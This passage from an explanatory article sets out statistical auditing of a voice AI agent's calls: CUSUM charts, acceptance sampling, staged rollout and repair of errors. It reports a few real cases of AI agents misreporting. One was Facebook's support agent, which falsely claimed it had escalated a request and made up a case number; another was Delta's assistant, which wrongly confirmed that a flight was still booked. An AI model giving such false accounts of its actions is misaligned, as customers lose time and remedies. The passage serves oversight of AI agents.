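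The company needs the daily chart as well as the seven-day average because the average reacts slowly to a sudden jump. On the first day of a jump, six of the seven days in the average predate it. After a doubling, the average would typically cross its limit on the third day, while the daily chart has a better than even chance of signalling on the first.

Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the smallest change that a comparison of two separate weeks will detect 80% of the time, where $\sigma$ is the standard error for one day:

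$$(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{7}}\;\sigma \approx 1.5\,\sigma.$$

For the invented company this is 1.7 points, nearly half the normal error rate. Pinterest can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% of the normal rate because the language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. Its system alerts the employee on call when a weekly change exceeds the threshold for that policy. By the formula, the invented company would need about 12,000 reviews a day to detect a 6% change, and it doesn't have that many calls.

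A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, makes better use of a small sample. Each day, the company adds the amount by which the estimate exceeds the centre line, minus a small allowance, to a running total. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the rule as

$$C_i=\max(0,\;C_{i-1}+y_i-k).$$

Here $y_i$ is the number of standard errors by which day *i*'s estimate is above the centre, and *k* is usually half the shift that the company wants to detect. The chart signals when the total passes a limit, *h*. If the invented company chooses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, it subtracts 4.16 points from each day's estimate, adds the result to the total and signals when the total passes 5.6 points. The total never goes below zero, so a month of low estimates can't build up a negative total that would delay the signal in a bad week afterwards.

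| Day (invented example) | Estimate | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.9% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Tuesday | 5.2% | 1.04 | 2.78 |
| Wednesday | 6.4% | 2.24 | 5.02 |
| Thursday | 5.1% | 0.94 | 5.96 |

No day reaches the 7.0% limit, but the running total triggers an alert on Thursday. If the three days before Monday were normal, the seven-day average would still be just below its own limit that day. The last day the total was zero, here Sunday, also gives a rough date for the start of the rise, which the company can compare with its release log.

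JMP's *Using ARL to determine the performance of a control chart*, from another statistics software company, compares ordinary control charts with CUSUM charts. When the average rises by one standard error (from 3.6% to 4.7% in the invented company), an ordinary chart takes about 44 samples to signal and a CUSUM about 10. When it rises by half as much, they take 155 and 38. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 samples compared with one every 370 for the ordinary chart.

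The total can also be updated after every review. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM of individual right and wrong answers to catch suppliers of AI models that passed an initial test but later got worse. If the invented company used this method to watch for a doubling of its error rate, each error would add 0.69 to the total and each sound call would subtract 0.04. With the paper's alarm threshold of 4.6, its formula gives a detection delay of about 316 reviews, or a day and a half. That threshold is low for daily auditing and would cause a false alarm perhaps every two months. The scores also work only if every review has the same weight, so the company would have to use a simple random or proportional sample.

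### One chart or forty-eight

Managers who see the overall chart will probably want one for each call type, language and agent version. If the company charted all 48 combinations mentioned earlier, and each chart gave a false alarm once in 370 days, the company would get a false alarm about every eight days. Each point would be based on about four reviews, so the charts would also miss most real problems. SigmaXL warns that adding extra tests to a chart to catch small shifts also leads to frequent false alarms.

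The overall chart can miss a serious problem in a small stratum. If the error rate for "other" calls doubled from 20% to 40%, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point, and the daily chart would signal about 2% of the time. A separate chart for the 25 "other" calls in the Neyman sample would signal about 27% of the time, and almost every time if five days were pooled.

Four charts, one per stratum and each pooling a week of results, are a reasonable compromise. If only one chart shows a signal, the company should review more calls from that stratum before doing anything drastic.

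### Passing or failing a day's bookings

Control charts help people notice changes, while acceptance sampling helps them decide whether to accept a particular batch. The main purpose of acceptance sampling isn't to estimate quality, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* from NIST, the US standards institute. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed tables of sampling plans at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1920s and early 1930s, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, another textbook chapter. The US military later used the method for bullets, because testing every bullet would have used them all up.

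A plan starts with a lot, meaning a batch produced under conditions uniform enough to judge it as a whole. The inspector draws *n* items at random and accepts the lot if no more than *c* are faulty. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that the lot passes is

$$P_a=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Plotted against the error rate, this chance forms the plan's operating characteristic curve, which shows how well the plan separates good lots from bad ones. Suppose that the invented company treats each day's 2,500 bookings as a lot, reviews 50 of them and permits four errors:

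| True error rate for bookings (invented example) | Days that pass |
|---|---|
| 2% | 99.7% |
| 4% | 95% |
| 6% | 82% |
| 8% | 63% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 15% | 11% |
| 20% | 2% |

At the usual error rate of 4%, the bookings fail on one day in 20. If the rate rose to 10%, they would still pass on 43% of days, so a pass is weak evidence that the rate hasn't risen. By convention, a sampling plan should pass 95% of batches at the acceptable error rate and only 10% at the rate the customer wants to reject. To meet that standard for rates of 4% and 10%, the company would have to review about 150 bookings a day and allow up to ten errors.

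A double sampling plan reduces the work by requiring a second sample only when the first is unclear. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single and a double plan for a lot of 1,000 items. Under the single plan, the inspector checks 134 items and accepts the lot if there are no more than three faults. Under the double plan, the inspector checks 88 items, accepts the lot if there is at most one fault, and rejects it if there are four or more. If there are two or three, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the lot if the total is no more than four. Both plans accept under 8% of lots with 5% faulty items, but when only 1% are faulty, the double plan requires about 106 inspections on average rather than 134. Double sampling suits phone calls well because the recordings are still available the next morning if a second sample is needed.

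No audit plan of this size is enough to verify very strict error limits. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post that applies these methods to AI agents, suggests 0.1% as a possible limit for incorrect refund decisions. By the rule of three, the invented company would need about 3,000 reviews without such an error to be confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At 38 refund calls a day, that would take 79 days.

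A factory can reject a bad batch by sending it back to the supplier, but finished calls can't be sent back, so it isn't obvious what "rejecting" a day of them could mean. For administrative records, *Attribute Sampling Plans* suggests inspecting everything from the period and redoing the faulty work. tianpan.co gives similar advice for code written by AI agents. If three of 50 sampled changes are faulty, it recommends that a person review the rest of the batch and audit the agents' recent work.

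For the invented company, this would mean reviewing the other 2,450 bookings for $12,250. If 10% of them were wrong, it would find 245 errors worth $4,900. That fails the break-even rule, and the company would also have to do this review on one ordinary day in 20. By the textbook's formula, the plan does guarantee that no more than about 5% of bookings would stay wrong in the long run, however bad the agent became, provided that reviewers miss nothing and the company can repair every error.

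In most cases, when a day's bookings fail the audit, the result should lead to a decision about whether the agent can keep taking bookings the next day. Searching the calls already made for the particular fault takes less work than reviewing them all.

### Responding to a signal

The company should decide in advance how it will respond to audit results, because a manager who has just released a new version will find reasons to wait another day.

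| Signal (invented example) | First response | If the problem is real |
|---|---|---|
| One day above 7.0% | Review another 200 calls from that day | Roll back the agent if a new version caused it |
| CUSUM total above 5.6 points | Sort recent errors by stratum, cause and version | Reverse the change that came just before the rise |
| Several errors with one cause | Search logs and transcripts for that fault | Correct the instruction or the tool |
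| One very harmful error, such as a refund to the wrong account | Stop the agent from taking that action | Review all recent calls with that action |
| No errors all day | Check the recordings and the reviewers' work | Review the sample again |

Pinterest first treats a sudden rise as suspect, because false positives tend to push up estimates of rare problems. When an alert fires, the language model labels the same sample again, and experts check the violating posts that affect the estimate most. In the invented company, a second reviewer would start with errors in information calls, because each of those affects the estimate most. But the company shouldn't plot the corrected figure on the chart, because the centre line comes from days without this extra check.

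The second sample of 200 calls costs $1,000. The company should judge it separately from the first, because it took the second sample only after the first came out high. If it counted a second estimate above 5.4% (halfway between the normal rate and double that rate) as confirmation, it would confirm about 88% of real doublings and only about 5% of false alarms.

Reviewing more random cases is of little use when the errors have one cause. Prove AI, which sells tools for managing AI systems, gives the example of a company that checks 200 of 40,000 invoices and finds three errors, all from one supplier's invoice layout. The software may be misreading nearly every invoice with that layout and hardly any others. Because the sample was random, the estimated error rate of 1.5% is still sound for the invoices as a whole, but it doesn't show where the errors are. Prove AI is therefore only partly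 right that such a pattern undermines the sampling arithmetic.

The same can happen with calls. If a fault affects 30 of the invented company's 10,000 calls, doubling a simple random sample from 200 to 400 raises the chance of including at least one of them only from 45% to 70%. But once a reviewer has found one call in which the agent confirmed a booking that isn't in the log, a search for the same mismatch can find similar calls in minutes. Transcript searches miss more calls, because speech recognition makes mistakes and the agent can phrase the same wrong answer in many ways.

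Rolling back to an earlier version of the agent is the quickest remedy when a release caused the problem. Rollback is easier if the company first gives the new version only some of the calls. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of AI systems for data analysis, describes a forecasting agent that handles a subset of transactions and is rolled back automatically if its accuracy falls. According to the survey, current systems don't yet automate monitoring and recovery smoothly.

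Audit samples of a voice agent's calls are too slow to trigger such a rollback on their own. If reviewers randomly chose 100 calls a day from each version, the difference between the two error rates would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points after one day and 1.2 after five. The company would need about a week to be confident that the new version made twice as many errors as the old one. Failed tool calls are a cruder measure, but software can count them on every call and react within the hour.

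Suspending a whole call type is expensive because people have to take over the calls. The invented company would need about 22 people to handle its 1,000 refund calls at eight minutes each. A narrower suspension may be enough. The agent could keep collecting the details while employees approve each payment, which would take six people at two minutes per refund.

### When to review fewer calls, or more

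In 1942, Dodge described a system in which inspectors check more when a characteristic is important and less when quality has been good. The standards that grew out of the US military's wartime sampling system put this into practice with three levels of inspection: normal, tightened and reduced. For a lot the size of the invented company's daily bookings and an acceptable error rate of 1.5%, the American standard Z1.4 requires 125 reviews with at most five errors under normal inspection. Tightened inspection also requires 125 reviews but allows at most three errors. Reduced inspection requires 50 reviews and allows at most two errors. If reduced inspection finds three or four errors, the lot still passes, but normal inspection resumes.

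Tightening the error limit after a failed day can catch more bad days without extra reviews. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a scheme by Romboski (1969) that switches to a stricter limit after a failed lot and back again after the next one that passes. The invented company could allow four errors in 50 bookings on normal days and only two after a failed day. If the error rate stayed at 10%, the share of days that pass would fall from 43% to 16%. At the usual 4%, it would fall only from 95% to 93%.

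A documented example of relaxing review in stages comes from criminal justice. Recidiviz is a nonprofit that builds software for prisons, probation and parole. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, sets out the phases for its Meetings tool, which transcribes face-to-face meetings and organises the important information from them:

| Phase | Staff using the tool | Human review | Weekly limit |
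|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1–2 | Every output, within two business days | 20 meetings |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5 | Every output, alongside automatic scoring | 50 meetings |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10 | 10%, including all flagged outputs | 200 meetings |
| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | A "statistically meaningful" sample, alongside automatic scoring of every output | None |

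Recidiviz sorts the tool's errors by their likely consequences. A "BAD" output could lead to the wrong official response, such as by recording that someone uses drugs when they said they don't. A "PARTIAL" output has significant mistakes that cause hassle but no such danger. The rates of both must be below thresholds before the tool moves to the next phase, and the thresholds get stricter each time. If errors rise and stay high, the tool goes back a phase. After full release, people still check every output flagged as BAD or PARTIAL, plus a sample of those rated GOOD.

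The weekly limit is sensible, and a company with thousands of calls could copy it for each new call type. It keeps full review practical while the tool is new and restricts how many people a bad version can affect. Inagaki doesn't publish the thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are, but they can use the limits to estimate how long good evidence takes to collect. By the rule of three, reviewers would need about 300 meetings without a BAD output to be confident that the rate was below 1%. At phase 2's limit of 50 meetings a week, that would take six weeks.

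The third phase could mix flagged and random cases. If flagged outputs count towards the 10% and the automatic judge flags 15 of the week's 200 meetings, only five of the 20 reviews are left for random checks. A separate quota for random reviews would prevent this.

The invented company might consider halving its sample after two good months. That would save $500 a day, but the chance of detecting a doubling on the first day would fall from 56% to about 30%. The company could reasonably accept this if the agent hadn't changed, none of the charts had signalled, and the small strata kept their minimum quotas.

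The company should go back to 200 reviews when it releases a new version, changes its refund policy, adds a language or gets a confirmed signal. Inagaki also warns that the AI models underneath a product can change unpredictably, so last month's low error rate may not hold even if the company changes nothing.

Coverage can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. A Prove AI post describes invoices from small suppliers growing by 30% while the sample stays at 200. If the number of reviews for that group doesn't change, people check a 23% smaller share of its invoices (not "nearly a third", as the post says), while the overall share barely changes. The invented company can catch this by recalculating its quotas each month from the latest call volumes.

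## Which errors can still be put right when they are found

When reviewers find a fault, the company can fix the agent to protect future callers. Whether it can still help people who have already called depends on what went wrong and how long the fault took to find.

### Four classes of error

| Class | Invented call | What the company can do the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects itself | The agent says a parcel will arrive on Thursday, but it is due on Wednesday | Nothing: the courier's text message gives the right day |
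| Correctable on notice | The agent refunds $15 of the $130 that the company owes for a faulty lamp and its return | Pay the other $115 |
| Can only be compensated | The agent confirms a sofa delivery without booking it, and the customer takes an unpaid day off to wait | Book a new delivery and pay for the lost day |
| Cannot be undone | The agent reads a customer's new address to her violent former husband | Warn her and help her stay safe, but he still knows the address |

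An error corrects itself only if the caller notices the right information before acting on the wrong information. A company will be tempted to put too many errors in the first class, because the correct information usually exists somewhere. In a dispute that reached the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, the phone company EE agreed that it had misled a customer in two calls, presumably handled by people, but argued that a follow-up text message had told her the correct terms. She didn't pay the full balance for her device, and EE recorded this on her credit file. EE offered her £75, and one of the service's investigators upheld her complaint.

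The best-known case of wrong automated advice, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), depended on the same point. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided it as a small claim. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's rules didn't allow applications after travel, and the reply linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

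Moffatt booked a flight for the next day, then booked the return flight on 16 November. A correction within four days of the chatbot's advice would have come before the second purchase. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" on 8 February 2023, 89 days after the advice, when only money could put the error right. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. It rejected Air Canada's argument that the company wasn't liable for what its chatbot said.

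### How an error changes class

Suppose a customer of the invented company has until 30 June to return a coat she bought in a sale, but on 20 June the agent tells her she has until 30 July. If a reviewer hears the call the next day, the company can text her the correct date. If the reviewer hears it on 2 July, a text is too late, but the company can still accept the coat because it set the deadline itself.

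The company would have fewer options if somebody else had set the deadline. For example, if 30 June was the last day to claim cashback from the coat's manufacturer, the company could only pay the customer what she had lost. A public body's AI could make the same mistake about the last day to appeal against an eviction. If a caller lost her home as a result, a later payment wouldn't really make up for it.

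Some errors have to be corrected sooner than any audit could find them. In Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence*, a man called Pete describes giving his card details to a website offering a free gift, then realising that it was probably a scam. Trying to stop the payment, he took 25 minutes to reach a person at the retailer whose name the scammers had used. Reaching one at Action Fraud, the UK's fraud reporting centre, took about 45 more, and he had to go through the automated systems twice. A reviewer who heard those calls the next morning might have learned something about the phone menus, but Pete's money could already have been gone.

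Whether an error can be put right also depends on what the company is willing to undo. *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, describes how Colleen McCarthy asked Delta's AI assistant to cancel her flight to Los Angeles and keep her flight home. The assistant confirmed that the flight home remained booked, but the refund record she posted lists both flights. According to her, Delta's staff said they couldn't restore the trip, and a new one-way ticket would cost nearly twice as much. This is one passenger's account of a chat, not a phone call. But an airline could probably correct such an error if the plane still had an empty seat, and whether it does is largely a matter of policy.

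### How many callers a fault reaches before anyone hears it

Some faults recur because they have a lasting cause, such as a wrong line in the agent's instructions. Write *f* for the sampling fraction. Each faulty call then has a chance *f* of entering the sample, and the chance that the *j*-th faulty call is the first one in the sample is $(1-f)^{j-1}f$. The average position of that first call is

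$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} j\,(1-f)^{j-1}f = \frac{1}{f}.$$

With a sampling fraction of 2%, a fault reaches about 50 callers on average before the first case enters the sample. This average is the same for common and rare faults, although a common fault produces its 50 cases sooner. The number varies widely by chance. Half of all faults enter the sample within their first 35 cases, but about one in 20 takes more than 148.

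Reviewers don't recognise every error they hear. If they catch a share *s* of them, and the company needs *k* cases before it sees a pattern, the average becomes

$$\frac{k}{f\,s}.$$

When reviewers catch 80% of errors, a fault reaches about 63 callers before a reviewer reports the first case. If the company needs three cases before it suspects a common cause, the fault reaches about 188 callers.

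The numbers differ between strata because the Neyman sample covers some more thickly than others:

| Stratum (invented example) | Sampling fraction | Faulty calls up to the first reported case | Up to the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.25% | 100 | 300 |
| Bookings | 2.5% | 50 | 151 |
| Refunds | 3.8% | 33 | 99 |
| Other | 5% | 25 | 75 |

A wrong statement about opening hours or return deadlines would therefore reach three times as many people as a faulty refund before anyone reported it. The company can accept that if most errors in information calls are harmless or easy to correct. It should check whether they are, because a customer who is told the wrong return deadline may miss the real one.

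The formula gives too low a number for very common faults. If a fault affects 500 calls a day, the first day's sample will almost certainly include one of them, but the reviewers won't start until the next morning, after 500 callers have been given the wrong answer.

When a fault is rare, most of its errors may be too old to correct by the time it is found. Suppose the agent gives wrong return deadlines, the callers it misleads have anywhere from 0 to 30 days left before the real one, and the first case is reported after 63 callers have been misled. If the agent misleads ten callers a day, that report comes after about six days, and about 56 of the 63 still have time to return their goods. If it misleads one a day, the report comes after about two months, and only about 15 still have time.

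Sampling alone is therefore acceptable only for faults where the company could find and fully compensate 63 callers, or 188 if it is slow to notice the pattern. 63 errors would cost $1,260 at $20 each, but $315,000 if each one sent a $5,000 refund to the wrong account.

One-off errors, such as mishearing a single street name, have no shared cause to search for, so finding one in the sample doesn't help callers affected by other one-off errors.

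### Repairing a fault

Suppose three errors in the sample have the same cause. Since a release on 10 June, the agent has told some callers that they can return sale goods within 60 days, which is the period for full-price goods. The correct period for sale goods is 30 days.

The company should first write down exactly what the agent said, what it should have said, when the fault started and which calls it could affect. "Wrong information about returns" is too vague, because reviewers would have to check every call about returns. The release log usually gives the start date, but the company should check a few calls from before that date in case the fault is older.

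The company then searches its stored records. It has 3,000 calls about returns since 10 June, and in 120 of them the agent said "60 days" or "sixty days". In a cascade, the company can search the language model's text output, which has no recognition mistakes because it was written before being turned into speech. For a speech-to-speech system, it has to rely on a transcript. If the fault were a missing action, such as a booking that the agent confirmed but never made, reviewers would compare the agent's claims with the action log.

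Reviewers then check the 120 calls. Looking for one sentence takes perhaps two minutes, so each check costs $1. They confirm 108 cases, and in the other 12 the agent correctly described the rule for full-price goods.

The search will have missed some calls, and the company can estimate how many with the sampling method it uses for missed complaints. Reviewers check a random 300 of the 2,880 calls that the search didn't return and find two more cases. That suggests the search missed about 19 cases and found roughly 85% of the affected callers. Because the estimate rests on only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed is wide, from about 2 to 69. The company can't use the three errors that prompted the search to test it, because the search phrase came from them.

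The wording of the two missed answers is more useful than the estimate. The agent said "two months" in both, so the company can run a second search for that phrase.

The company can also reach the remaining callers without identifying them. It texts all 3,000 the return deadlines for their own orders, starting with the closest deadlines. Callers who had received the right answer lose nothing by reading it again. This works for errors that a message can correct, but if the company owes callers money, it has to know which ones.

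Some customers will have called from a withheld number or a relative's phone, so the company should send the correction to the contact details on the order. An employee should write the message, or the company should use a fixed template, because the agent that gave the wrong answer may give it again.

Some errors can be put right with a single email. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one at the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap. Because of a typo, an email to a customer listed 24 rolls for $69.50 instead of 48. The customer questioned it, and an AI agent confirmed the wrong price. The company shut the agent down, sent a correction and dealt with the cause. The shutdown stopped new cases while the company found out what had happened, though it may look excessive for one wrong answer.

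If a customer's deadline has already passed, the invented company should accept returns until the date the agent gave. A company that argues about such cases can easily spend more than it saves. Air Canada said it had offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, less than a third of the damages it later had to pay.

The last step is to confirm that each repair worked. IBTimes UK's *Legally Dead and Cut Off* reports an audit of the US Social Security Administration, which wrongly recorded 12,504 living people as dead in 2025. The agency generally corrected the records, but 45% of the corrected cases lacked the required documentation. About 1% of the people affected, or about 125 if that rate applies to all of them, didn't get their benefits back after the correction. An employee who checked only the death record would have considered those cases closed.

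The company also has to fix the agent and test it again with the question it got wrong. TIGTA (2026), the inspector general for the IRS, the US tax agency, told an IRS director in June 2025 that a chatbot for tax collection had broken links and inadequate answers. An audit from June 2026 lists the recommendation to fix them as open. In the meantime, anyone who used the chatbot could run into faults that the agency already knew about.

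### How long to keep the records

A search can only find calls whose records the company has kept. If it deletes recordings and transcripts after 90 days, a fault that affects one caller a day becomes very hard to repair. It takes 188 days on average for three cases to be reported, and by then the company has deleted the records of about 98 of the 188 affected calls.

The customer is unlikely to have a record either. Moffatt had a screenshot to prove what the chatbot had written, and sent it to the airline 86 days after the conversation. Someone who got the same advice by phone would usually have only a memory of it. If the company has deleted its own copy, it would be fair to believe a caller whose account matches a known fault from those weeks.

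Companies shouldn't keep all call records forever, because recordings contain card numbers, health details and the voices of people who never expected to have them stored for years. EU data protection law also forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need it. A reasonable compromise is to delete the audio first and keep the agent's side of the conversation and the action log until the period for disputes ends. As soon as reviewers suspect a fault, the company should suspend deletion for any calls the fault might have affected.

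### Callers who never complain

Many callers who get a wrong answer never find out, and others give up without calling back, so the company has to search for errors that nobody reports. In the invented company, 255 of the day's 360 calls with an agent error don't set off the complaint trigger.

Emma, a voice agent that answers the phone at some English doctors' surgeries, asks patients why they are calling and sends a written request to the staff. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by a local patients' watchdog, describes a woman in serious pain who needed to see a doctor that day. The agent kept repeating itself and couldn't understand her. She ended up in tears, was told to go to hospital, and hung up. Her call would have counted as answered in the surgery's figures, so they would not have shown the failure.

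Judith Butterfield, 71, had difficulty speaking after a stroke. According to NR Times' *Stroke survivor 'upset and frustrated' that AI receptionist couldn't understand her* (2026), she tried five times to book an appointment and then registered with another surgery. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* adds that the AI receptionist asked her not to use speakerphone, which she needed because she could use only one hand. Her old surgery has since withdrawn the system.

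Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, gave a different account, saying that callers can ask for a human at any time and that over nine in ten patients say things have improved. Both accounts could be true. If the developer surveyed only patients who completed a call, its figure would leave out people like Butterfield. Healthwatch Doncaster acknowledges that it has the opposite bias, because people mostly contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong. It also found that the system works well at some surgeries and that some patients, particularly younger ones, prefer it.

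Nobody knows what share of the dissatisfied patients complained. Healthwatch Doncaster gives no estimate and notes that almost no surgery counts the people who gave up. Customers often don't respond even when a company asks them directly. In the Taobao experiment, they rated only 17% of chats. Some organisations also don't look at the answers they get. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the IRS's chatbot tells people who complete a short survey that the agency is collecting the information to improve its service, but IRS officials told auditors that they neither collect nor review the answers.

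The agent can also stop a caller from complaining further by claiming that help is on the way. Mitchell describes a man who spent days asking Facebook's AI support agent to pass his request to a person. It said that it had done so and gave him a case number, but when he questioned this, it said that it had made the number up. Many people would have waited for a reply instead. During that wait, an error that the company could have corrected once notified might become one for which it could only offer compensation.

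The company can help some of these callers notice the error by sending a message after every action, with details taken from its database rather than the agent's account of the call. The lamp customer would have read "We have refunded $15" a minute after the agent told her that it had refunded everything. Such a message costs almost nothing and covers all 10,000 calls. It doesn't help callers who were given wrong information when no action was taken, and, as happened with EE's customer, someone can receive a message and still believe what they did before.

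Evidence of people giving up can also be found outside the complaint figures. Surgeries told Healthwatch Doncaster that their phones went quiet while the front desk got busier. The invented company could count callers who hang up after repeating themselves, email it the same day or close their accounts within a week. It could also keep a list like the surgeries' of phone numbers that always go straight to a person, and add callers whom the agent has repeatedly failed to understand. Hardly any patients knew about the surgeries' list, and some surgeries let them join only by email or online form.

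### When to take a call type out of sampling

By the break-even rule, the threshold for each call type is the $5 cost of a review divided by the error rate:

| Call type (invented example) | Error rate | Full review pays if an error costs more than | Cost of full review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1% | $500 | $30,000 |
| Bookings | 4% | $125 | $12,500 |
| Refunds | 10% | $50 | $5,000 |
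| Other | 20% | $25 | $2,500 |

At an average loss of $20, all four call types stay in the sample, although "other" calls are close to the threshold. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and the company can repair half of those, the threshold for refunds rises from $50 to $125.

By the same arithmetic, reviewing calls afterwards is never worth doing for errors that nobody can undo, however terrible they are, because the chance of repair is zero. Listening to the call the next day won't make the customer's address secret again. These errors have to be caught beforehand, so the agent shouldn't be able to take an irreversible action until a person has approved it, whatever the average loss for that call type.

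Approving a single action costs less than reviewing a whole call. If 50 refunds a day exceed $1,000 each, an employee spending two minutes on each one could check them all in less than two hours, at a cost of about $50. The employee should hear the caller state the amount and the account, since a transcript can contain the same mistake as the refund. An automatic judge is a poor replacement for the employee, because judges' scores differed sharply from people's on whether an agent had obtained confirmation before irreversible actions.

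Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three criteria for deciding when an agent needs software that watches it as it works and can stop it or bring in a person. The need grows with the stakes of the agent's actions, how hard they are to reverse, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do.

Its examples are helpful but can't be applied directly to phone calls. It lists financial transactions and sending communications as irreversible, which, read literally, covers every refund and arguably every sentence a voice agent speaks. In practice, some refunds are easier to correct than others. The company can top up a refund that was too small at any time, but it needs the customer's cooperation to recover the excess from one that was too large, and it may never recover money that went to a stranger.

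Affordances, the actions an agent is able to take, are the criterion that a company controls most directly. An agent that can look up an order but not change it can still give wrong answers, but it can't cancel anything. If it can change an address and then send a replacement, one misheard street name can lead to a lost parcel. The company can cap the refunds that the agent may issue, or make cancellations take effect only after 24 hours. The delay makes a mistaken cancellation reversible, because a customer who reads the confirmation message that evening can still keep her booking. The delay helps much less if the company relies on the audit alone to spot mistakes, because about 98% of calls will never reach a reviewer.

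Partnership on AI lists scheduling as a low-stakes task, which is right for a haircut but not for every appointment. Emma was taking appointment requests when it failed to understand the woman in serious pain. Her condition made the stakes high, so a company that rates severity only by call type will miss such cases. It should also let what the caller says override the call type, so that a caller who mentions an injury, a medicine or a threat reaches a person even if she only wants to move a delivery.

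Even rare errors can do serious harm. Wrong death records made up only 0.22% of the death reports the Social Security Administration processed, about a sixteenth of the invented company's rate, but according to IBTimes UK such an error can close a person's bank account and delay tax refunds.

An average of $20 can also leave out the people who lost most. If the company calculates it from the refunds and compensation it pays, a customer who never complains counts as a loss of zero, however much she lost. The company should therefore estimate losses from the severity grades in the random sample, where callers who never complain appear in proportion to their numbers. Even then, the average shows little about who bears the losses. If the agent mostly fails people with strong accents or speech difficulties, its mistakes may harm the same few customers repeatedly.

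Matthew Arthurs, writing in Insurance Thought Leadership, recommends settling which decisions an AI system may make before choosing an audit percentage. He sorts decisions into those a machine may make, those where it advises a named person, and those reserved for people. He also cites guidance from the US association of state insurance regulators, under which an insurer's controls should match the potential harm to consumers. That standard is stricter than the break-even rule, because a call type with a low average loss can still include a few calls that could ruin somebody. The invented company could satisfy both by making such calls a separate type. For example, most address changes could stay in the sample, while any request to read out an address would go to a person.
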